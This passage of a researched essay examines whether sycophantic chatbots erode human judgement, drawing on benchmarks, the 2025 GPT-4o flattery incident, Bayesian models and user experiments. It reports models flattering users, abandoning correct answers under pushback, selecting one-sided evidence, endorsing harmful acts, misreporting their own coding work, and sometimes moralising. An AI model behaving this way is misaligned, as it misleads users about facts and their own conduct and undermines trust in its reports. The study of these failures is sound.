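# Whether AI systems that never disagree degrade human judgement over time

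## How much AI systems agree, and how judgement is measured

Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn to reply from vast amounts of text, and people ask them for advice as well as facts. These chatbots tend to side with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Researchers disagree about how it affects people's judgement over months and years. Some argue that constant agreement removes the correction that good judgement depends on, so errors accumulate. Some critics reply that people still decide better with an agreeable assistant than they would alone. Others think the damage comes from letting the assistant do the thinking, whether or not it agrees.

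A tenant who is about to move out might plan to withhold the last month's rent and let his deposit cover it, even though his lease forbids this. He explains the plan to a chatbot, adds that the landlord has been slow with repairs, and asks for an opinion. A friend who had rented for years would probably tell him to read the lease, but the chatbot may well reply that the plan sounds fair and offer to draft a letter to the landlord.

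### The forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user when the facts or the merits do not warrant it. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes it as "telling someone what they want to hear". *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy about facts, about evaluations and about feelings. It also distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, in which a model produces statements with no basis in reality or in its data. A reply can be sycophantic even if every sentence in it is accurate. Unlike human flattery, a model's sycophancy needs no motive, because it is a by-product of how developers trained the model.

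The tenant could encounter sycophancy in several forms. In the simplest, he writes that deposits exist to cover the last month's rent, and the chatbot accepts the false claim and builds on it. Most early tests checked for this form.

A chatbot may also correctly tell a user that his lease rules out a plan, then apologise and withdraw the answer when he insists. A test called SycEval measured this kind of retreat in three commercial models, using questions in mathematics and medicine. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that SycEval found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of the interactions. That figure includes cases in which a user corrected a wrong answer and the model moved to the right one, which few people would call a fault. More troublingly, the models changed right answers to wrong ones most often when users' rebuttals included respectable-looking citations.

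The chatbot may also affirm the tenant's conduct without addressing the facts, by telling him that after all those late repairs he is only standing up for himself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. It can occur even when the model contradicts the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply disagrees with what they wrote but still flatters them. The behaviour is hard to detect because such questions have no answer key.

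Finally, the chatbot can write him a letter in which every sentence is true and every argument supports his side. A fact-check would find no false statements, but the one-sided selection may still matter a good deal. In 2025 experiments on political attitudes, which Iyer also summarises, Steve Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts did more than validation to make people's views extreme.

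### Why training rewards agreement

After a language model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further to produce the kinds of replies that raters or users judge favourably. If people give slightly higher marks to replies that take their side, this training pushes the model towards taking their side, although nobody asked for that. A rater who holds a mistaken belief is also badly placed to reward a reply that corrects it. Researchers were already studying this behaviour in 2023, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which later studies regularly cite. In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, which is some evidence that people do favour replies that take their side.

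The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and, according to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback when it adjusted the model's personality. Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had found the model "slightly off". OpenAI promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy.

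This diagnosis fits the mechanism and shows that developers can increase or reduce sycophancy. But it comes from one company and concerns one bad update, and it does not prove that ratings explain every sycophantic reply.

### Do the models never disagree?

The largest comparison of models with human advisers comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 models on three collections of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a newspaper columnist or a Reddit user. The second contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements that mention a harmful or irresponsible act, such as faking a supervisor's signature. For the advice and the harmful acts, another language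 model sorted the replies by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against human readers.

The study's headline finding is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Counts in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), show that models affirmed users on the advice questions 77% to 94% of the time, averaging about 87%, while the human rate was 39%. That is a gap of about 48 percentage points, and more than twice the human rate. The 49% therefore can't be a relative difference, which would put the models at only about 58%. It is probably the average of the results for the three collections (48, 51 and 47), although the 47 is the rate at which models endorsed harmful acts, with no human rate for comparison.

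The 87% figure leaves out every reply that took no explicit stand. On the advice questions, those made up between 57 and 86% of the models' replies, depending on the model, and 68% of the humans'. Cheng and colleagues excluded them because human readers could not agree on which were neutral and which implied approval. When they are included, outright endorsement falls to between 11 and 40% of all replies, depending on the model, against 12% for humans. Most of the models still endorse more often than people do, but two small ones, from Mistral and Qwen, do not. The usual reply to a request for advice therefore gave advice without taking an explicit stand, and the sycophancy appears when a model does pass judgement.

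The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit quarrels. The researchers had picked posts with a verdict against the poster, so the human rate was zero by construction. They allowed only two answers, in the wrong or not in the wrong, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The 51% alone therefore doesn't show whether the models were lenient towards the user or unable to judge quarrels, though the rate rose to 56% when they could answer freely. Either way, nearly half of these posters would have been told they were at fault. Endorsement of the harmful acts ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

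All 11 models sometimes disagreed with users, so "never" is not literally true of any of them. The tests ran between March and August 2025 on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A newer measure covers models from the summer of 2026. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, asked how far a model's stated support for a factual claim shifts with what the user seems to believe. They took 349 claims and generated 32 messages about each, some from a believer's point of view and some from a sceptic's, while screening out any message that contained real evidence. Other language models then read each message and each reply and estimated the probability that its writer attached to the claim. Within each claim the researchers fitted a line:

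logit(c) = α + β · logit(v)

Here v is the probability that the user's message conveys, c is the probability that the reply conveys, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The intercept α represents how plausible the claim is to begin with. The Pander Score is the slope β, averaged over all claims and multiplied by 100. A score of zero means that the reply does not depend on the user's opinion, and a score of 20 means that it moves a fifth as far as the user's opinion does.

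To illustrate the scale, suppose a model would tell an undecided user that a claim has a 30% chance of being true. With a score of 28, the model would convey about 44% to a user who is 90% sure the claim is true, and about 19% to one who is 90% sure it is false. With a score of 70, it would convey 67% and 8% to the same two users.

A real model received both scores because Botas and colleagues ran their test twice, once with messages that discuss the claim and once with messages that assume it is true and assign a task. They kept only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered.

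| Model (developer) | User discusses the claim | User assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | +28 | +70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | +16 | +65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | +14 | +34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | +1 | +19 |

In conversation, one leading model hardly defers to the user, and several others defer only a little. But all 18 models tested scored higher for deference when given a task to complete. For example, a tenant who asks whether he may withhold rent has a fair chance of being told that he may not. He is less likely to be told this if he asks for a letter announcing that he will withhold it.

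The test covers only English and stops after one exchange, so it cannot detect a model that gives way on the third objection. The size of the scores also depends on which language models are used as judges, though the ranking barely changes. A model could also earn a low score by never changing its answer, since the test never includes good evidence against it.

Developers publish assessments of new models in safety reports called system cards. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released before autumn 2026, was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise. Training against flattery can make a model too negative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its own work about four times as often as Astra.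 This is a related behaviour, but the tasks did not test whether a model sides with a mistaken user. Both companies were evaluating their own models.

Many AI models agree more readily than a human adviser would, sometimes even when the user is wrong. How much more readily varies greatly with the model and the kind of request. This is a weaker claim than saying that they "never" disagree, but it is still serious.

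### What worse judgement could mean

The obvious measure of judgement is accuracy, or how often a person's answers or decisions are right. Measuring it requires somebody who knows the right answer. That may be easy to arrange for a medical question, but for a family quarrel the nearest substitute is the opinion of a crowd of strangers.

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and says she is 90% sure of each answer, but gets only 70 right. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A man who also gets 70 right, but says he is 70% sure of each answer, is equally accurate and well calibrated. The woman's overconfidence would lose her money if she bet on her answers. Someone who is 90% sure should be willing to stake £9 for the chance of winning £1. If she made that bet on all 100 answers, she would win £70 and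 lose £270.

Suppose someone answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and is 70% confident in her answers. An agreeable chatbot could raise her confidence to 90% without changing any of her answers, and a test of accuracy would not detect the harm. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so studies that record only how certain people feel do not measure it either. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, certainty about political questions such as gun control rose by about four percentage points after a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. That rise might be a bad sign, but it is not by itself an error, because opinions on gun control cannot be scored for accuracy.

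Willingness to reconsider shows in how people respond to challenges or contrary evidence. Researchers often measure a proxy instead, such as readiness to apologise after a quarrel. A person who abandons a sound view at the first objection also has poor judgement, so more willingness to reconsider is not always better.

Unaided judgement is how well people judge without the AI. It can fall while their results with the AI improve, much as a driver who always follows satellite navigation may arrive on time and still not know the way. To measure it, researchers have to test people without the AI.

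A claim about judgement over time also requires more than one measurement. Suppose someone judges 60% of cases correctly and would reach 75% after a year of ordinary practice. If she spends that year using an agreeable chatbot and stays at 60%, she has failed to improve. If she falls to 50%, her judgement has become less accurate. Both outcomes are worse than ordinary practice, but people usually mean only the fall to 50% when they talk about degraded judgement. A single test at the end of the year, with no earlier score and no comparison group, could not show whether she had got worse or only failed to improve.

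### Compared with what?

The size and meaning of an experiment's result depend on what the comparison group did. Researchers have four main choices. They can give the comparison group no AI, which tests whether people would have been better off without the conversation. They can provide a neutral AI that supplies information without taking sides, which separates the effect of agreement from the other effects of using a chatbot. They can use an unmodified commercial model, which tests whether a deliberately agreeable version does anything that the ordinary product does not. Or they can compare the agreeable AI with one instructed to challenge the user.

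Comparing an agreeable AI with one that challenges users produces the largest differences, and these are misread most often. Rathje and colleagues ran several comparisons side by side. As Iyer reports the results, relative to the control group, the sycophantic chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points, and the disagreeable one made them less extreme by 2.28 points. A study with only those two chatbots would have found a gap of about five points. Attributing all of it to flattery would be a mistake, because nearly half came from the disagreeable chatbot. In principle, such a gap could appear even if the agreeable AI had no effect.

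Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group in their experiments on people. In the live conversations, they compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". This comparison shows that the two kinds of reply affect people differently, but not whether talking to the flattering chatbot left people worse off than talking to nobody. The researchers left out a neutral group because people often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval, so a truly neutral adviser may be difficult to build.

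An unmodified model can behave differently from one topic to the next. When Cheng and colleagues gave their participants' personal quarrels to off-the-shelf GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models endorsed the users' conduct about as often as the deliberately sycophantic chatbot did. In Rathje and colleagues' political conversations, however, GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. A deliberately sycophantic chatbot may therefore be representative of ordinary models in personal quarrels but exaggerate their behaviour on political topics such as gun control.

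## The argument that agreement removes the correction judgement needs

Some researchers fear that agreement does lasting harm to the people who receive it. Du and colleagues warn that users who get used to affirmation may reflect less and become worse at correcting themselves. Myra Cheng, who led the comparison of 11 models with human advisers, told her university's news service (Stanford, 2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. *In defense of social friction* (2026), a comment in *Science*, raises a similar concern. Du and colleagues describe a risk rather than a measured decline, and Cheng was expressing a worry.

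The reasoning behind these fears has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People's judgement stays accurate only if they find out when they are wrong.
2. Disagreement from others is one way in which they find out.
3. Agreeable AI does not supply that disagreement.
4. People use such AI in place of sources that would have supplied it.
5. They do not notice the loss, or they do not allow for it.
6. Their judgement therefore drifts away from the truth.

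All five premises are empirical. It is obvious without a study that other people sometimes point out our mistakes, though how much we learn from them compared with events is an open question. Any of the other four premises could turn out to be false. Whether the conclusion follows is a different kind of question, which researchers have studied using mathematical models in which they assume the premises and work out what happens to a person's beliefs.

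The argument holds only if its premises are true of the same person at the same time. If the tenant shows the chatbot's letter to the friend who has rented for years, he still hears the objection. If he treats the chatbot's approval as politeness, it does him little harm.

### Why accurate judgement depends on feedback

In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for recognising typhoid fever early. He felt patients' tongues, announced that they would develop the disease, and was always right. His predictions came true because he was carrying the infection from one tongue to the next on his fingers, but each new case seemed to confirm a skill he did not have.

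The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce what he called wicked learning environments, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more precise by separating the learning setting, where people gather experience, from the target setting, where they use it to predict or choose. Experience is a good guide only if the two settings match.

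Their example is a personnel manager who selects job candidates with a test. Suppose she hires only people who score above 10. She never finds out how the others would have performed, so she can't tell how well the test separates good employees from bad ones. Hogarth and colleagues call this case C, in which the judge sees only part of the evidence. Now suppose that everyone she hires also gets an excellent mentor. The new employees do well and she credits the test, although the mentors may deserve the credit. This is case E, in which the judge's own decisions alter the evidence she learns from. The typhoid physician is an extreme instance of case E. People can also go wrong because circumstances have changed since they learned, or because they rely on something irrelevant, such as a candidate's looks.

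More experience may not cure these problems. A manager who has watched 100 successful candidates knows no more about the rejected ones than a manager who has watched ten. Hogarth and colleagues add that people usually assume the cases they have seen are representative. Even someone who knows that cases are missing has no clear rule for correcting the error.

An agreeable chatbot most resembles the filtered data of case C, because the tenant receives the arguments for withholding his rent and not those against it. But his own opinion determines which arguments he receives. If he had written that withholding rent seemed wrong to him, he might well have received the opposite ones. As with the physician, his own behaviour shapes the evidence that seems to confirm his view.

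The physician's touch made his diagnoses come true, but agreeing with the tenant cannot change the lease. The landlord's reply can still correct the tenant, though late and at some expense. In personal quarrels, even this correction may fail. A man who hears from a chatbot that his sister is being unreasonable may stop calling her. She then turns cold towards him, and he takes her coldness as proof that the chatbot was right.

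Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions were very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had adequate opportunity to learn them, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. A nurse who senses that a newborn is developing an infection can meet both conditions, but a trader who senses that a stock will rise fails the first, because the stock's price already reflects useful public information.

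Most of the questions people ask chatbots for advice on lie somewhere between these examples. Human relationships are fairly regular, but people get slow and ambiguous feedback on whether they were right to leave a job or cut off a friend. Another person's objection may be the only feedback they get before deciding, though that person may be wrong. The argument is therefore most persuasive where people can learn to judge better but feedback from events is slow. It is weaker where mistakes quickly become obvious, as when a computer program fails to run, or where nobody can predict the outcome.

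Kahneman and Klein also explain why agreement could mislead even people who try to be careful. Confidence often depends much more on how consistent the available information is than on how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can produce great confidence. Five approving replies from one chatbot, all based on the user's own account of events, are this kind of evidence.

Neither paper fully establishes the first premise, however, because both concern how people acquire good judgement. They give strong reasons to expect that someone who never receives feedback won't become skilled, but they don't show that someone who already judges well gets worse when the feedback stops. A tenant who has learned to read a lease may still be able to read one after a year of flattery. The theory therefore gives stronger support for a failure to improve than for drift, and evidence on professionals who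 get little feedback could help to close that gap.

### Do people lose the correction, and do they notice?

People valued organised disagreement long before chatbots existed. Kahneman and Klein recommend the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member writes down reasons why. They recommend it because organisations tend to suppress doubts and objections once they have committed to a plan. Powerful people surrounded by yes-men also hear few objections. If chatbots cause harm by agreeing, they do so by giving ordinary people this problem, which used to affect mainly bosses.

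The comparisons with human advisers showed that many AI models are, to some degree, too reluctant to disagree. It is harder to establish that people use them in place of other advisers. Stanford's report says that almost a third of American teenagers use AI for "serious conversations" instead of reaching out to other people. This figure is self-reported, and we don't know what those other people would have said. Some friends flatter too, and some of these teenagers might otherwise have talked to nobody. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) presents evidence that users come to treat sycophantic AI as a source of advice comparable to friends and family. That is a step towards replacing them, but a person can consult both.

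There is better evidence that people often fail to notice sycophancy as it happens. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problem-solving tasks with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. Nobody told them whether the chatbots differed, and half reported no difference. One participant explained that someone absorbed in a problem keeps following the same approach. Yet when the researchers asked about chatbots in daily life, 12 of the 24 described replies that had become inconsistent as the chatbot adjusted them to agree with the user. People may therefore know that chatbots tend to be sycophantic and still miss it in the conversation they are having.

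Some users notice sycophancy and discount what they read. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses users' online discussions of ChatGPT, about 9.5% of which expressed serious concern about sycophancy. Some of these users concluded that feedback that would validate any position was meaningless. Flattery is unlikely to make them overconfident, but they still aren't getting any correction. Other users welcomed the validation and compared it to therapy. People who discuss sycophancy online have probably thought about it more than most, so these discussions can't show how common either reaction is.

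### Two feedback loops

Writers on sycophancy often speak of a feedback loop, but they may mean either of two processes. One happens in the mind of a single user. She mentions a belief to a chatbot, which affirms it. She becomes more confident, sees less reason to check, and asks her next question in a way that takes the belief for granted. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, point to a similar process with search engines. People who worry about coffee tend to search for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", without realising that their wording has biased the results. A search engine can only select from existing pages, whereas a chatbot can write new text to fit the question.

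In the other feedback loop, the developer trains each new model on users' preference for agreeable replies. This loop takes months and involves millions of people, whereas a user can become more certain of a belief in an afternoon.

Either loop can operate without the other. A model that is no longer being trained could still reinforce one user's mistake for years, and users might reward flattery because they enjoy it, even if they don't believe it. Developers can interrupt the training loop by giving less weight to users' approval, as OpenAI promised to do after its GPT-4o update, while users can interrupt the belief loop by asking somebody else.

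Users' approval may not be the only cause of agreement. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a request for help as a request for verification, or may continue a text in line with what the user has written. They also cite research in which a user's stated opinion overrode what the model had learned. If these mechanisms matter much, a model trained without any approval ratings would still be agreeable.

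### How five supportive messages change a belief

An example shows how agreement can affect someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague has been taking credit for her work, and she tells an adviser about five incidents, one at a time. An honest adviser would support her suspicion each time with probability 2/3 if she is right and 1/3 if she is wrong. But her adviser is a sycophant who always supports her, so she receives five supportive messages.

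If she is certain that the adviser is honest, each message doubles the odds that she is right, because an honest adviser is twice as likely to support a correct suspicion as a mistaken one. The odds rise from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of 97%.

Now suppose she allowed from the beginning for a probability s that the adviser was a sycophant. The probability of receiving n supportive messages in a row is then:

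if she is right: R = s + (1 − s)(2/3)ⁿ

if she is wrong: W = s + (1 − s)(1/3)ⁿ

Since she started at 50%, the probability that she is right becomes R/(R + W).

| Supportive messages | She trusts the adviser fully | She gave 5% to its being a sycophant | She gave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 65% | 56% |
| 3 | 89% | 80% | 56% |
| 5 | 97% | 76% | 53% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 57% | 50% |

A sycophant would have supported her whether or not she was right, so the messages contain no information and her belief should have stayed at 50%. After five messages she is overconfident by 47 percentage points if she fully trusted the adviser, 26 if she was slightly suspicious and 3 if she was very suspicious.

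The figures in the slightly suspicious woman's column rise and then fall. An honest adviser would rarely support anyone ten times in a row, so unbroken agreement becomes evidence of flattery. By the tenth message, she thinks it 86% likely that her adviser is a sycophant. In this example, the damage depends almost entirely on whether the woman considers that her adviser might be flattering her. The fully trusting woman's arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that her adviser is honest, so every message makes her belief less accurate.

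### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

Chatbots supply reasons and examples as well as approval. Batista and Griffiths modeled a person who receives evidence selected to fit her opinion. Like the woman above, she is a Bayesian reasoner, who revises her beliefs by the rules of probability.

She starts with some data, d₀, and assigns a probability p(h | d₀) to each possible explanation h. She picks one explanation, h*, according to those probabilities and mentions it to the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore h* and return an example from the real world. She would arrive at the true explanation after enough of these examples, provided it was among those she considered. A sycophantic chatbot returns the kind of example she would see if h* were true. She doesn't know this and treats the example, d₁, as if it too came from the real world.

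Batista and Griffiths then averaged her new beliefs over every explanation she might have mentioned and every example she might have received:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

On average, her beliefs have not changed. The chatbot drew its example from her own expectations, so she could learn nothing about the world from it.

Individual beliefs can change a great deal even when the average does not. Suppose 100 people each give the true explanation a 40% chance and a false one a 60% chance. After long conversations with this chatbot, about 40 of them will be almost certain of the truth and about 60 will be almost certain of the falsehood. The average probability they give to the truth is still 40%, but they have lost the doubt that the evidence warranted. Forecasts are commonly scored by the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, where zero is perfect. By that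 measure, the group's average error would grow from 0.36 to about 0.60. In the model, then, judgement does drift, but because people grow overconfident, not because they abandon right answers for wrong ones.

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction on 557 people with a modified version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed a rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received another sequence from a chatbot.

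Most people who see 2-4-6 guess a rule narrower than the true one, such as "numbers that increase by two". A chatbot that replies with 8-10-12 gives a valid example, but it fits both the guess and the true rule, so it can't distinguish them. The sequence 2-8-14 would show that the guess was wrong. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the chatbot, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

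| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the task without further instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. Their confidence also rose, by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 9.5 in the confirming group. Confidence fell by 20.6 points among people who received contradictory sequences and by 56.8 among those who received random ones. Even in the random group, about 70% never found the rule, but most of the group had evidently realised that their first guess was wrong, so their confidence was considerably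 better calibrated.

The experiment supports the idea that selected evidence can mislead people even if every item is valid. It provides less evidence about flattery. The chatbot that praised people was no worse than the ordinary one at helping them find the rule, and its figure was higher. When the ordinary chatbot produced an example of whatever the participant had just proposed, that may also have been an attempt to help.

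Batista and Griffiths found that people shown random sequences discovered the rule five times as often as people using the ordinary chatbot. But the difference in discovery between the confirming chatbot and the contradicting one was small enough to be due to chance. The contradicting chatbot also helped only half as many people as the one that ignored their guesses and gave random sequences. Random sequences probably rule out several mistaken ideas at once, whereas a chosen counterexample may rule out only the latest guess.

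In the random group, 16% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group, and this uneven dropout may have somewhat distorted the difference in confidence. Participants took a median of 5.4 minutes and had nothing at stake in the rule. None of them knew the answer at the start, so the experiment could show that a chatbot kept them from learning, but not that it made good judgement worse.

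### When the chatbot tells only truths, and when the user knows

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated much longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They wanted to explain why some people became convinced of outlandish beliefs after weeks of talking to a chatbot. One of them, an accountant named Eugene Torres, started by using the chatbot for office tasks and came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

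Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure that it is. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion chosen at random according to her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, inventing evidence if necessary. The chatbot is sycophantic in a proportion π of the rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

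Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who assumed it was impartial. An impartial chatbot almost never misled her, but one that flattered her in every round misled her in half of the conversations. She ended up certain of whichever view she happened to express first. Even when the chatbot flattered her in only 10% of rounds, it misled her significantly more often than with no flattery. They also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It misled users less often than the sycophantic chatbot did at every setting, so the falsehoods alone do not explain the result.

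The researchers suggest a π of 50 to 70% for real models, based on the SycEval test. This is probably too high, because the test's total includes justified corrections. According to Batista and Griffiths, models went from right to wrong in only 14.7% of cases.

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the chatbot from inventing anything, but it could still mislead people by choosing which of its two true findings to report. When a user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. A flattering chatbot can do so whenever at least one of the two findings supports the belief, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Over a hundred such exchanges, a user who believes the findings are a fair sample will tend to grow more sure of the false belief, as long as she keeps voicing it. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate of false certainty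 considerably, but the rate still increased with π.

In another version, the user knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often this one was sycophantic. She began by treating every value of π as equally likely and revised her estimate during the conversation. Her risk of becoming certain of the falsehood was far lower than a trusting user's. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the chart for informed users stops at 1.5%, while the one for trusting users goes up to 60%. Informed users still became certain of the falsehood significantly more often when π was between 10 and 50% than when the chatbot was always impartial. The rate declined when π was 60% or higher.

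This differs from the example of the five messages, where suspicion removed most of the harm and unbroken agreement revealed the sycophant, because the adviser in that example always flatters. Its messages are worthless, and a suspicious listener can learn to ignore them. The simulated chatbot flatters in some rounds and reports honestly in others, so its replies contain some real evidence that a sensible user should not ignore.

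Suppose the woman with the difficult colleague knows that her adviser flatters in exactly half of its messages and is honest in the rest. It will support her with probability 5/6 if she is right and 2/3 if she is wrong. Five supportive messages should now raise her confidence from 50% to 75%. But if her suspicion is false, she has a 13% chance of receiving five such messages in a row, compared with 0.4% from an honest adviser. She can therefore become more confident in a false suspicion even if she reasons correctly and knows how often she is being flattered. A chatbot that flatters nearly all the time is easier to detect, which is why the risk in the simulation falls again at high values of π.

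The two calculations also differ because the example follows a single sequence of messages, whereas Chandra and colleagues counted rare extremes. On average, their informed users behaved much like the suspicious woman. When the chatbot flattered heavily, they learned to distrust it and stayed near 50%.

Mathematics also limits how often an informed user can go badly wrong. If she starts at 50% and her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the values of π that she thought equally likely. If it happened more often, her 99% confidence would be too high. This limit does not apply to the trusting user, because she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The result for informed users is therefore real but small. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at this scale, and they quote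 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

Restricting the chatbot to truths and informing the user did not eliminate the problem, even when done together. The truthful sycophantic chatbot misled informed users more than the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces than fabrications do.

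They present their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. Real people may do worse. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and carried on anyway. But a real person can also do better than the simulated one by paying less attention. The trusting user in the simulation treats all 100 replies as fresh evidence about the world, while many people forget most of what a chatbot tells them or never take it very seriously.

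### Whether a little flattery is enough

Another model gives a different answer about mild sycophancy. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe belief as something that changes continuously under two opposing forces. In the simplest version, in which the user has no initial leaning towards truth or falsehood, their equation reduces to:

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

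H is the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to the false belief, so it is zero when she thinks the belief is 50% likely. The term aH is the feedback that pushes her further in whatever direction she already leans. Its strength, a, is how much the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how much she responds to flattery. The other term, which contains sinh H, is her natural tendency to return to an open mind. Sinh H is nearly equal to H when H is small but grows much faster when H is large, so this pull becomes stronger as her views become more extreme.

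The outcome depends on whether a is greater than 2r. If r is 0.5 and a is less than 1, a user who leans slightly towards the false belief drifts back to 50%. If a is 2, she becomes about 90% sure of it and stays there, while a user who leans slightly towards the truth becomes equally sure of the truth. Since a is a product, it is zero if the chatbot doesn't echo the user or if she is indifferent to flattery.

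In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, weak flattery does no lasting damage, and harm appears suddenly once the feedback passes a threshold. But in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, trusting users were already at greater risk when one reply in ten was sycophantic. The results differ because Ghosh and colleagues gave their simulated user a tendency to recover, and Chandra and colleagues did not. Researchers can't determine mathematically which of these users is more like a real person.

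In a fuller version of their model, Ghosh and colleagues let the chatbot pass on evidence from the internet. If this evidence is authentic and strong enough, it can overcome the feedback and correct a user's firmly held false belief. But if the chatbot picks only sources that suit the user's opinion, the evidence adds to the feedback. In all three models, all of the user's new evidence comes through the chatbot. This assumes that the chatbot has replaced every other outside source of correction, which is one of the things the argument has to prove.

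## Experiments in which people talk to an agreeable AI once

The mathematical models describe hypothetical users whose beliefs and forgetting follow equations. To find out how real people respond, researchers randomly assign participants to chatbots that differ in how readily they agree, then compare what the participants think, intend or produce afterwards. People who worry about sycophancy rely heavily on these experiments, most of which consist of one short conversation.

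### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from the Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked quarrels in which the community had ruled against the poster but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's conduct or agreed with the community, then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. They also rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they would be to make amends, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

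In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved of it. Cheng and colleagues showed participants four examples to help them remember a conflict, and steered them towards minor, ambiguous ones. This spared people distress and left room for their opinions to change.

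The table shows how far the average rating in the flattered group differed from the average in the criticised group.

| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
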